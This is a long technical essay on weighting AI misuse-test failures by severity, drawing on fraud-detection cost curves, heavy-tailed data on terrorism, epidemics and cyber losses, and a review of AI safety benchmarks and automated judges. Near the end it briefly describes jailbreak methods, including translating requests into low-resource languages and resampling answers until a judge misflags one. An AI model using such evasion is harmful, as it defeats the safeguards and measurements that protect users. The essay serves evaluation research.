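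An ROC curve can be drawn one transaction at a time, starting with the most suspicious. On an ordinary ROC plot with 200 frauds, each fraud caught raises the curve by half a percentage point. On Fawcett's plot, a fraud that accounts for 20% of the money lost to fraud raises it by 20 points, and a fraud of one euro hardly moves it. If every false alarm costs the same, the horizontal axis is unchanged, and the area under the new curve is the probability that the detector scores the transaction containing a randomly chosen fraudulent euro higher than a random legitimate transaction.

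The cost curve of Drummond and Holte can be adapted in the same way. Suppose there are $n_+$ frauds with mean severity $\bar s$, and $n_-$ legitimate transactions, each of which costs $c$ if it sets off a false alarm. Let $W$ be the severity-weighted miss rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. The frauds have a total severity of $n_+\bar s$, and by definition a share $W$ of it falls on the misses. The total cost of the errors is therefore

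$$W\,n_+\bar s+F\,n_-c$$

Dividing by the highest possible cost, $n_+\bar s+n_-c$, gives the normalised expected cost:

$$W\times PC(+)+F\times\bigl(1-PC(+)\bigr),\qquad PC(+)=\frac{p(+)\,\bar s}{p(+)\,\bar s+p(-)\,c}$$

As with the strict and lenient models, only the right end of the line moves. The point-line duality between the two plots still holds, because a classifier's horizontal position on Fawcett's plot is $F$ and one minus its height is $W$.

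Severity enters this formula twice. Mean severity sets the bank's position on the horizontal axis, and how severity is divided between caught and missed frauds sets the right end of each line. If every fraud doubled in size, the bank would move right along the axis and the lines would not change. Making the amounts more unequal while keeping the same mean could move the right ends of the lines, but not the bank. A single enormous fraud moves both the bank and the right ends of the lines.

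Dirks and Poole's alternative, the impact curve, plots the unnormalised total value of the decisions against a ratio such as the price of copper to the cost of processing ore. In their mining example, two sensors sorted 363 rock samples, and one was better only within a certain range of that ratio. The height of the curve is in multiples of the processing cost. An equivalent plot for misuse could express harm in multiples of one false refusal.

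### A comparison that reverses

Petrides and Verbeke's comparison of a tree and a forest illustrates the effect of the correction. On an ordinary cost plot, the tree's line runs from 0.001 on the left to 0.280 on the right, and the forest's runs from 0.018 to 0.318. The tree's line is lower at both ends, so the tree has the lower cost at every value of PC(+), and there seems to be no reason to consider the forest.

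Weighting the misses by amount moves the right end of the tree's line up to 0.517 and the right end of the forest's line down to 0.113. The lines now cross where

$$0.517x+0.001(1-x)=0.113x+0.018(1-x)$$

This gives $x\approx0.04$, and the forest is cheaper everywhere to the right of that point.

The bank's position depends on its fee. Frauds made up 0.15% of the transactions on the test day, and the average fraud in the training data was about €120. Petrides and Verbeke didn't know the true fee and tried €1, €2 and €5. If we ignore the small fee on frauds that the bank catches, the normalised costs are as follows.

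| Fee per alarm | PC(+) | Single tree | Cost-sensitive forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0.15 | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| €2 | 0.08 | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| €5 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The forest is cheaper than the tree when the fee is below about €4.20. Above that, its roughly 2,400 extra false alarms a day cost more than the extra fraud it catches. Using the correct average cost of a miss, €120, for the position on the axis is not enough to choose correctly between them. An analyst who did so but kept the plain miss rates would choose the tree at every fee, including those at which the forest is cheaper.

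### When average costs are good enough

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, tested how far average costs can be trusted. Their measure, weighted accuracy, gives every miss the average cost of a miss and every false alarm the average cost of a false alarm. It equals one minus the normalised expected cost on an ordinary cost curve, so severity enters it only once. Apart from the costs that even a perfect classifier incurs, they write the total cost as

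$$\bar C_{\text{miss}}\times\text{misses}+\bar C_{\text{alarm}}\times\text{false alarms}+\sum_{\text{errors}}(\text{cost of the error}-\text{average for its class})$$

Weighted accuracy leaves out the total cost, but this made little difference on data about departing customers and loan defaults. It ranked simulated classifiers in nearly the same order as total cost did, even though the spread of individual costs was often about as large as their average, or larger.

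Lombardo and colleagues then added a few "massive" customers who accounted for a chosen share of total revenue. The two rankings still mostly agreed if these customers brought in less than about 40% of the revenue, or if they made up at least 5% of all customers. The rankings stopped agreeing when 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue. The earlier list of 100 requests, where one request accounts for 91% of the severity, is well within the range where average costs fail.

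These limits are probably too generous for real classifiers. The simulated ones flagged cases at random, so their misses had no systematic relation to cost. In real classifiers, misses and severity can covary, and the results for the tree and the forest show that this covariance can be large and either positive or negative.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) tested content moderation classifiers and weighted each error by how strongly human annotators agreed on the correct answer. On a large set of online comments, one classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a cost-weighted error rate of 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments that people also disagreed about. The two measures still ranked models almost identically, with correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98 across the paper's data sets. This supports the more reassuring half of the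 result, that a plain error rate may pick the right model even when it gives the wrong level of cost.

However, the costs in that test varied only mildly. Kang and Mussmann's formula assigns about seven times as high a cost to misjudging a comment when all ten annotators agree as when they split six to four. Agreement also measures how clear a case is, which may have little to do with how much harm it does. Everyone can agree that a crude insult is toxic, while experts may disagree about whether a technical question helps someone build a weapon. Kang and Mussmann used agreement because content moderation has no external record of costs like the one banks have for fraud.

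### What banks know and misuse testers don't

A bank knows the amount of a transaction before it decides whether to investigate, but nobody knows the severity of a request to an AI model before the model responds, and usually nobody finds out later. A refusal leaves no record of the harm it prevented, and a user who gets help may do nothing with it or might have succeeded anyway. Petrides and Verbeke had a milder version of this problem in the charity data, since people who give nothing have no donation to record. They used a regression to estimate what each non-donor would have given, which was feasible because the training data included over 3,000 actual donations.

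A bank can weight each missed fraud by the loss recorded in its accounts. Correa Bahnsen's card data alone contained about 3,500 frauds, worth €895,154 in total. There have been almost no AI misuse catastrophes from which to estimate severity, and the field can't wait for more. A severity weight for a biological weapons request therefore has to come from expert judgment, a model of the attack or an analogy with past disasters, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

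Card fraud also has a much lower maximum loss than AI misuse. A missed fraud can't cost more than the transaction, and card limits keep transactions fairly small. Losses from misuse are limited only by the size of the population or the economy.

Plentiful data also let researchers control how the largest losses affected their tests. Höppner and colleagues grouped the frauds into low, medium and high amounts and put similar numbers from each group in the training and test halves. Researchers can't split a misuse test this way if it has only one request in its highest severity class.

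## Terrorism, epidemics and cyber losses: how heavy the tails are

Because there have been so few AI misuse catastrophes, the best evidence on how unequal the harms are comes from older records of terrorist attacks, epidemics and cyberattacks. Nearly all of these records have heavy tails, but statisticians disagree about how heavy. The heaviness of the tail affects how much of the harm comes from the worst cases and how many test items a tester needs.

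The standard model is the Pareto distribution, a pure power law. Above some minimum size $L$, the chance that an event exceeds $x$ is

$$S(x)=\left(\frac{L}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the tail index. Many papers report the exponent of the density instead, which gives the relative frequency of events of size $x$:

$$f(x)=-\frac{dS}{dx}=\frac{\alpha L^{\alpha}}{x^{\alpha+1}}$$

The density exponent is the tail index $\alpha$ plus one, so a density exponent of 2.4 means a tail index of 1.4. A reader who mistook 2.4 for the tail index would conclude that the worst 1% of events cause about 7% of the harm, when the fit implies 27%. Papers on epidemics often report $\xi=1/\alpha$ instead, and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail.

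### Terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed a database of attacks since 1968, of which 9,101 had killed at least one person. They estimated from the data that the power-law tail begins at 12 deaths, and it contains 547 attacks. They fitted the exponent by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed data most probable. The density exponent is 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06, so the tail index is 1.38. The power law passed a goodness-of-fit test that ruled out a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve.

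The average fatal attack killed 4.35 people. The attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749, about 7% of all the deaths in the database. Under the fitted power law, a record like this has roughly a one in four chance of containing at least one attack that large. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) puts the chance at 11% to 35% after allowing for uncertainty about the shape of the tail. Clauset and his co-authors adapted an existing model that uses political and economic conditions to predict how often terrorists attack. By contrast, the adapted model's highest prediction for any attack was fewer than ten deaths.

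The index for deaths and injuries combined is 1.02 for attacks in the industrialised countries of the OECD and 1.51 for attacks elsewhere. For the 19 attacks with chemical or biological weapons, it is only 0.5. These attacks most resemble what people fear from AI, but 19 is a small sample, and Clauset and colleagues note that the casualty figure for the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high.

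### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean 4.9 million. The Black Death killed nearly 138 million people, about 39% of all the deaths on the list. They modelled the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths using a generalised Pareto distribution, the shape that extreme-value theory predicts for events above a high threshold. They estimated $\xi$ at 1.62, which gives a tail index of about 0.62. Changing each death toll at random by up to 20% did not alter the conclusion that the index is below 1. But the standard error of $\xi$ is 0.52, so a rough 95% interval for the tail index runs from 0.4 to 1.7.

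Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, doubted that the data follow a power law. He found that a lognormal fits all 72 epidemics, whereas a power law fits only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. The fitted power-law index was 0.34 at that cut-off, rose to 0.45 at about 360,000 deaths, and passed 1 at the highest cut-offs. Such a rise is expected with lognormal data but would be unusual for a true power law with an index below 1. Corral also simulated lognormal data and got the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as evidence of a power law. The usual estimator can't distinguish the two, because it assumes a power law and always returns a positive $\xi$. The historical record is also incomplete. It lists only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people.

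Corral nevertheless thinks that a power law is plausible in theory. Suppose each infected person infects $R$ others on average. Outbreaks with $R$ below 1 die out early, and outbreaks with $R$ above 1 grow until people take measures that push $R$ back towards 1. In the simplest model, $R=1$ produces a power law with an index of one half. There is an even simpler route to a heavy tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that growth rates without a heavy tail can still produce death tolls with one. If the logarithm of the death toll $X$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $\alpha$, then

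$$P(X>x)=P(\log X>\log x)=e^{-\alpha\log x}=x^{-\alpha}$$

This mechanism suits anything that spreads by copying itself, including computer worms.

A separate data set supports a very heavy tail. Marani et al. (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled epidemics since 1600, measured their intensity relative to population and duration, and found a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71. The 0.71 must be the tail index, because the exponent of a power-law density has to exceed 1 for the total probability to equal 1.

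### Cyber losses

Researchers have usually measured data breaches by the number of personal records exposed. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008 and found that their sizes follow a power law above about 70,000 records. They report an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for $S(x)$, which is the tail index without subtracting one. With an index this low, total losses grow faster than the number of breaches, because a longer period is likely to include a larger maximum. At a steady rate of breaches, the total grows roughly as time to the power 1.4.

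Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted more than 20 distributions to a later list of 2,253 American breaches, using the whole list and not just the tail. A goodness-of-fit test rejected every distribution except the lognormal. They regard Maillart and Sornette's power law as indistinguishable from the upper end of their own lognormal. The lognormal fits less well for breaches of more than a million records, which account for most of the records exposed. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) compared a lognormal with a power law cut off at a maximum size, using hacks since 2014, and also found the two indistinguishable.

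The newest fit comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identified over 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. They ranked the events by number of victims, as a stand-in for economic loss. The fitted power law had a density exponent of 1.74, which gives a tail index of 0.74. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly better, but not significantly.

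Their paper itself confuses these exponents, which are easy to mix up. For events ten times as large, it gives a relative frequency of $10^{-1.74}\approx0.183$, but $10^{-1.74}$ is about 0.018, and 0.183 comes from $10^{-0.74}$. The conclusion that such events are about 5.5 times rarer is correct, but the printed exponent would make them 55 times rarer.

The index also depends on the unit of harm. Edwards and his co-authors cite a model in which the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power 0.76. If records have a tail index of 0.7, costs have an index of $0.7/0.76\approx0.92$, which means a lighter tail. But *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) summarises studies of cyber losses that found indices of 0.6 to 0.7.

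| Harm | Source | Tail index | Does a lognormal also fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per terrorist attack | Clauset and colleagues | 1.38 | No |
| Deaths per epidemic | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | Yes, according to Corral |
| Epidemic intensity since 1600 | Marani et al. | 0.71 | Not compared here |
| Records per data breach | Maillart and Sornette | 0.7 | Yes, according to Edwards and colleagues |
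| Victims per multi-victim cyber event | Henderson and colleagues | 0.74 | Yes |

### AI incidents

Records of AI incidents aren't yet enough to estimate a tail index for deaths or financial losses. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53, but this number measures publicity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity on ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents and treated the ratings as ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) studied incidents with self-driving vehicles and found that 96% had negligible or minor impact and only three had a substantial one.

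*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors by 21 open-weight language models, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any model. But the scale had only eight grades above zero, and a scale with a top grade can't measure how far a tail extends. Some risk modellers have instead used experts' estimates of the tail for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### From events to requests

These indices describe events, but a misuse test has to weight requests, and a request's severity is an average over its possible outcomes. Luck, such as whether a bomb goes off in a full or an empty street, makes severity more unequal across events but not across requests.

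In the terrorism data, the average number of people killed or injured was 2.4 in attacks with knives, 4.1 with firearms, 19 with explosives and 274 with chemical or biological weapons. These averages span a hundredfold range, but attacks with explosives alone ranged from one casualty to 5,213. Without the Tokyo attack, the average for chemical or biological weapons falls from 274 to about 11. Judging by these data, a list of requests about conventional attacks should have a lighter tail than the attacks themselves.

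Adding a request about a pandemic pathogen would greatly widen the range of severities, since the epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 4.9 million people on average. Very few people who made the request could cause an epidemic, which reduces the request's severity by an unknown factor. The indices above are therefore a rough guide to severity weights, and a tester should try several values.

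### How much of the harm the worst cases hold

In a Pareto distribution the worst fraction $q$ of events are those larger than $x_q=Lq^{-1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above 1, their share of all harm is

$$\frac{\int_{x_q}^{\infty}x f(x)\,dx}{\int_{L}^{\infty}x f(x)\,dx}=\left(\frac{x_q}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}=q^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

The worst 1% accounts for 10% of the total at an index of 2, about 27% at 1.4 and 66% at 1.1. Below 1, both integrals are infinite and the formula no longer applies, but in any actual list a few items account for most of the total. Sorting requests into severity classes doesn't solve this. Among requests above any threshold $u$, the chance of exceeding $x$ is $(u/x)^\alpha$. This is a Pareto distribution with the same index, so severity is as unequal within a class of "very severe" requests as it is across the whole list.

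The dispute between power laws and lognormals matters less here than one might expect, because a lognormal can also concentrate most of the harm in a few events. Under a lognormal, the worst 1% of events account for a share $\Phi(\sigma-2.33)$ of the total harm, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of severity and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit to malicious breaches by Edwards and his co-authors, with a $\sigma$ of about 3.3, puts 83% of the exposed records in the worst 1% of breaches. Corral's fit to epidemics, with a $\sigma$ of 3.6, puts about 89% of the deaths in the worst 1%. Both shares are higher than that of a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1, so a tester who prefers the lognormal still can't weight every miss equally.

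### How many items a weighted test really has

Weighting by severity makes a test less precise, because the result depends mostly on a few items. Let $w_i$ be the severity of item $i$ divided by the total severity, so that the weights add up to 1. If the model misses each item independently with probability $p$, the variance of the severity-weighted miss rate is $p(1-p)\sum w_i^2$. With $n$ equal weights it would be $p(1-p)/n$. The weighted test is therefore as precise as an equally weighted test with

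$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

items. This is the effective number of items. The earlier list of 100 requests, with severities of 1, 100 and 10,000, has an effective number of 1.2.

An equivalent formula is $n/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of severity divided by its mean. With the published means and standard deviations, it gives an effective number of about 170 for the 9,101 fatal terrorist attacks, about 4.5 for the 72 epidemics, and barely more than one for the 19 chemical and biological attacks. A test with one item for each event in one of these datasets, weighted by casualties, would be about as precise as an unweighted test with the effective number of items.

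Adding items helps less than it would in an unweighted test. For an index between 1 and 2, total severity grows in proportion to $n$, while the sum of squared severities grows as $n^{2/\alpha}$, because the largest items dominate it. The effective number therefore grows as

$$\frac{n^2}{n^{2/\alpha}}=n^{\,2-2/\alpha}$$

At a tail index of 1.4, using ten times as many items multiplies the effective number by only about 3.7, and multiplying the effective number by ten requires about 56 times as many items. At an index of 1.1, using ten times as many items multiplies the effective number by about 1.5.

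When the tail index $\alpha$ is below 1, lengthening a test from a thousand requests to a million brings almost no gain, because a longer list tends to contain a new worst item that outweighs the others. The sum of squared weights is the probability that two units of harm, picked at random from the total, come from the same item. In a long list it averages $1-\alpha$, however many items the tester adds. At an index of 0.7 the average is 0.3, the same value as for a test with 3.3 equally weighted items.

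Testers can avoid some of this by writing many requests for the worst class instead of sampling requests as they arrive. They still need a lot of them. Suppose a model misses none of $n$ requests drawn independently from the worst class. The highest miss rate that this result leaves open at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

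With 20 requests, $p$ is about 14%. If the worst class holds 91% of total severity, a perfect score on those 20 is compatible with a severity-weighted miss rate of nearly 13%, even if the model misses nothing in the other classes. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 requests without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Twenty rewordings of one request provide less evidence than 20 independent requests. The bound also applies only to the average over the class, so a few requests could have a much higher chance of a miss.

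### When the mean is infinite

A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less and no upper limit has an infinite mean. Expected harm uses mean severity, so every model that ever missed such a request would have infinite expected harm, and comparing two models would be meaningless. The economist Martin Weitzman made a well-known argument of this kind about climate change in his 2009 "dismal theorem". If uncertainty about the damage has a fat enough tail, then under standard assumptions about how people value losses, the expected loss is not finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Most of the epidemic and cyber indices are below 1, so the objection applies to misuse too.

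The size of the population or the economy limits real losses, and a limit can greatly change the expected loss, as the St Petersburg paradox shows. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ tosses. Each possible $n$ adds one dollar to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, yet Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the casino can pay out at most $2^{40}$ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected payoff is only $41.

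The St Petersburg lottery has a tail index $\alpha$ of exactly 1, so doubling the limit adds a constant amount to the mean. When the index is below 1, the limit matters more because the mean grows roughly as the limit to the power $1-\alpha$. At an index of 0.7, raising the limit tenfold doubles expected harm. Chen and Wang warn that putting bounds on an infinite-mean model can give "varying or even misleading results", and they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit real losses better. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real data set.

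The choice of limit matters much less for ranking two models than for estimating their harm. If both models face the same requests, a higher limit raises both estimates. When the tail index is below 1 and the limit is high, the ratio of their expected harms is close to the ratio of their miss rates on the most extreme requests.

Cirillo and Taleb build the limit into the estimate. They take the world population $H$ as the maximum death toll, $L$ as the minimum, and transform each death toll $y$ into

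$$\varphi(y)=L-H\log\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

The transformation barely changes ordinary values but sends $H$ to infinity, so a distribution without an upper limit can fit the transformed data. Reversing it gives a finite "shadow mean", which accounts for possible disasters larger than any on record. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a mean of 13.9 million for the recorded epidemics. Even 20.1 million may be too low, because their formula gives about 57 million with the scale and $\xi$ they report for this part of the tail.

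The result depends on the assumed shape of the tail as well as on the limit. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated the expected final death toll of an epidemic that had already killed a million. Past epidemics that reached a million deaths killed 21 million on average. The fitted lognormal gave about 109 million, and a power law with an index below 1 gave an infinite expected toll. The two finite estimates differ by a factor of about five.

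Thresholds avoid the mean altogether. Taleb advises against basing decisions about pandemics on an expected average, and Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranked data when an infinite mean is possible. For misuse, a tester could choose a level of harm $T$, such as 1,000 deaths, and estimate how often help from the model would lead to something worse:

$$\lambda(T)=\sum_i e_i\,p_i\,P_i(T)$$

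Here $e_i$ and $p_i$ are exposure and the probability of a miss, as before, and $P_i(T)$ is the probability that help with request $i$ leads to harm above $T$. $\lambda(T)$ has the same form as expected harm, but with a weight between 0 and 1 in place of severity, so it is finite whatever the tail index. Its weakness is that an attack that kills 2,000 people counts the same as one that kills two million. Plotting $\lambda(T)$ for many thresholds largely solves this. If one model's curve is lower at every threshold, that model is safer for anyone who prefers less harm, even if both means are infinite. If the curves cross, which model is safer depends on which sizes of disaster matter most.

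Threshold estimates are finite but can still be very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a cyber event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, with losses of perhaps $200 billion, should happen about once every 206 years. The standard deviation of that estimate across their resampled data sets is 621 years.

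## The review of 210 safety benchmarks: what pass rates leave out

Harms in the historical records vary so much in severity that testers have reason to separate mild failures from severe ones, but few AI tests do so. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. It records which risks each benchmark covers, how it measures them, and what connects those measurements to real-world harm. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as trends rather than precise measurements.

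Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a binary rate, such as the share of requests refused. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those (about 7% of all 210) justify the levels by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on their designers' judgment, take labels from a language model or give no reason. Many severity scales run from 1 to 5 without specifying how much worse each level is than the one below. The review covers bias and toxicity as well as misuse, so the 79% does not describe misuse tests alone.

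### Exposure without severity

Yu and colleagues propose a correction that needs no severity weights. They multiply the miss rate in each category by the share of real queries that belong to it:

$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

Prevalences and refusal rates give the first two factors of expected harm, exposure and the probability of a miss. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark built on 314 kinds of risk named in eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024.

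| Category | Miss rate | Share of queries | Misses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |

These figures differ from the ones in the paper's main table, where violence and extremism comes first with 11,500 misses per million and sexual content has 1,200. Those results don't follow from the formula, which gives about 1,500 for violence and 9,000 for sexual content with the refusal rates printed beside them. The appendix lists the two refusal rates the other way round, so the main table evidently has both the refusal rates and the results of these two categories swapped. Sexual content comes first with either set of refusal rates, and Yu and colleagues state in the appendix that its calibrated frequency is about ten times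 that of violence and extremism.

The miss rates differ by a factor of nine and the calibrated frequencies by a factor of about 1,000. Most of that spread comes from prevalence. Sexual content now accounts for 90% of the misses in the table, and I doubt many people would say it accounts for 90% of the harm.

Weighting by exposure alone is correct only if every miss is equally severe. When rare requests tend to be the severe ones, the plain miss rate may be closer to expected harm than the calibrated figure. A self-harm miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as a sexual-content miss for the two categories to contribute equally to expected harm. That is plausible if the sexual-content miss produces an explicit story and the self-harm miss helps someone die by suicide.

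Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because the correction multiplies every model's miss rate by the same number, but the total over categories can rank models differently. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, missed an average of 14.9% over the four categories, and Meta's small Llama 3 8B missed 17.1%. After weighting by prevalence, Opus has 20.0 misses per 1,000 queries and Llama has 13.7, because Opus helped more often with sexual content. But Opus does less harm if a miss in the other three categories is more than about 15 times as severe as one on sexual content.

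The prevalences are also weak evidence. OpenAI's moderation tool classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages in *WildChat* as sexual, and the collection has a higher rate of toxic messages than comparable ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and present the exercise as an illustration. Sample size is a larger problem for misuse. The most severe requests may arrive only once in ten million conversations, and a million conversations are too few to measure how often they occur.

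Exposure can also hide differences between models. In a second example, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises, and the same arithmetic applies to misuse. On suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each had 12.5% of their answers rated below "good". The estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the calculation gave its platform a 59% share of use and Claude's 3%. Per conversation, the burden was nearly 50% larger for Claude. A health agency needs the total to decide where to intervene, but the figure per conversation is the one a parent needs when choosing a chatbot.

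### A liability estimate without its tail

Yu and colleagues also express one benchmark result in monetary terms. On HarmBench, OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo complied with about 0.6% of copyright-related requests when testers inserted them into jailbreak templates found online. The paper's example is a platform where 1,000 users each send about ten queries a day.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million |
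| Share of queries that are relevant jailbreak attempts | 1% |
| Miss rate | 0.6% |
| Chance that a miss leads to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Loss per lawsuit | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round the factors to powers of ten and report roughly $10,000.

The last factor is supposed to be the expected loss, but it is not an ordinary mean. Yu and colleagues took the logarithms of 202 court awards, averaged the logarithms and turned the result back into dollars. That gives the geometric mean, which for a lognormal distribution equals the median. Half of all awards would be larger, some of them enormously so. The appendix puts the points two standard deviations below and above the average at $345 and $2.9 million, which is enough to recover the spread and the true mean:

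$$\sigma=\frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{2{,}900{,}000}{345}\approx2.26,\qquad\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}}=e^{\sigma^2/2}\approx13$$

If the awards are lognormal, the mean award is about $405,000 and the expected liability is about $180,000 a year. Awards above $2.9 million would make up 2.3% of cases and about 60% of the expected loss. Yu and colleagues say they wanted a baseline for typical conditions rather than a worst case, but an expected value has to include rare large awards in proportion to their probability.

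The lognormal shape is an assumption. The awards come from *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act* (Brady, Germano and Sprigman, 2022), where the most common award was the ordinary legal minimum of $750 per copyrighted work. More than half of the awards were below $6,000 per work, and nearly a fifth exceeded $30,000. The law caps damages at $150,000 per work, but a case can involve thousands of works, so the total has no fixed limit. *Dataset of Statutory Damages Awards in U.S. Copyright Cases (2009–2020)* (Brady, Germano and Sprigman, 2025) lists the total for each award. Averaging those totals in dollars would avoid assuming a lognormal shape, though one huge award could dominate the average.

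Other simplifications push the estimate up. The 0.2% is the number of new copyright lawsuits in a year, 3,944, divided by about two million takedown notices, so it leaves out infringements that no owner notices. The calculation also treats every lawsuit as ending in an award. Brady and colleagues counted 277 awards in contested cases over about eleven years, and another 2,701 in cases where the defendant failed to respond. That is about 260 awards a year, or 7% of the number of new lawsuits, although settlements cost money too. These errors may roughly cancel the missing tail here, but they would be far too small to do so if the spread were wider. Edwards and colleagues' lognormal for data breaches has a mean about 230 times its median, and Corral's for epidemics has a mean about 650 times its median.

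### Whether the judge counts misses correctly

Both calculations take the miss rate as given. In practice an automated judge usually decides what counts as a miss, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors enter the result. Let $\alpha$ be the true miss rate, $t$ the share of real misses that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

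$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models both have a true miss rate of 50%. If the judge has $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ on the first model's answers, the measured miss rate is 46%. If it has $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ on the second model's answers, the measured rate is 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, so a tester who checked only its overall accuracy would find nothing wrong.

False flags matter more as models improve. If a model's true miss rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of misses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will report 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate. Severity weights can magnify the error. In the earlier list of 100 requests, the worst request accounted for 91% of total severity. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of refusals of that request and made no other errors, it would report an average severity-weighted miss rate of 4.6% for a model that refused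 every request.

The choice of judge can even change which model appears weaker. Wan and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-2 and Llama-3 and scored the answers with their eight judges. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 a higher attack success rate than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool gave it a lower one (3.5% against 7.7%). The rates from the human labels were too close to separate the models, and six of the eight judges also put them within one percentage point of each other. The reversal therefore comes from two outlying judges, but a researcher who used only one of them would not have known it was an outlier.

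All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks that the human annotator found, so the judges were least reliable on the cases that determine the success rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges only on difficult cases. Its researchers attacked four open models with requests from HarmBench, kept the answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The labelers found only 1,437 harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. The first judge had mostly removed ordinary refusals, so this result doesn't show that judges guess on those. But an attack can raise its score by producing many answers until a judge wrongly flags one as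 harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false flags. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

The errors also depend on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models judge explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If judges also find severe technical requests harder than crude ones, their errors will correlate with severity, and a larger test won't remove the bias.

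A judge may check for refusals rather than harm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only searched for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first of the eight by the first measure and last by the second. When the researchers read 50 of the selected answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

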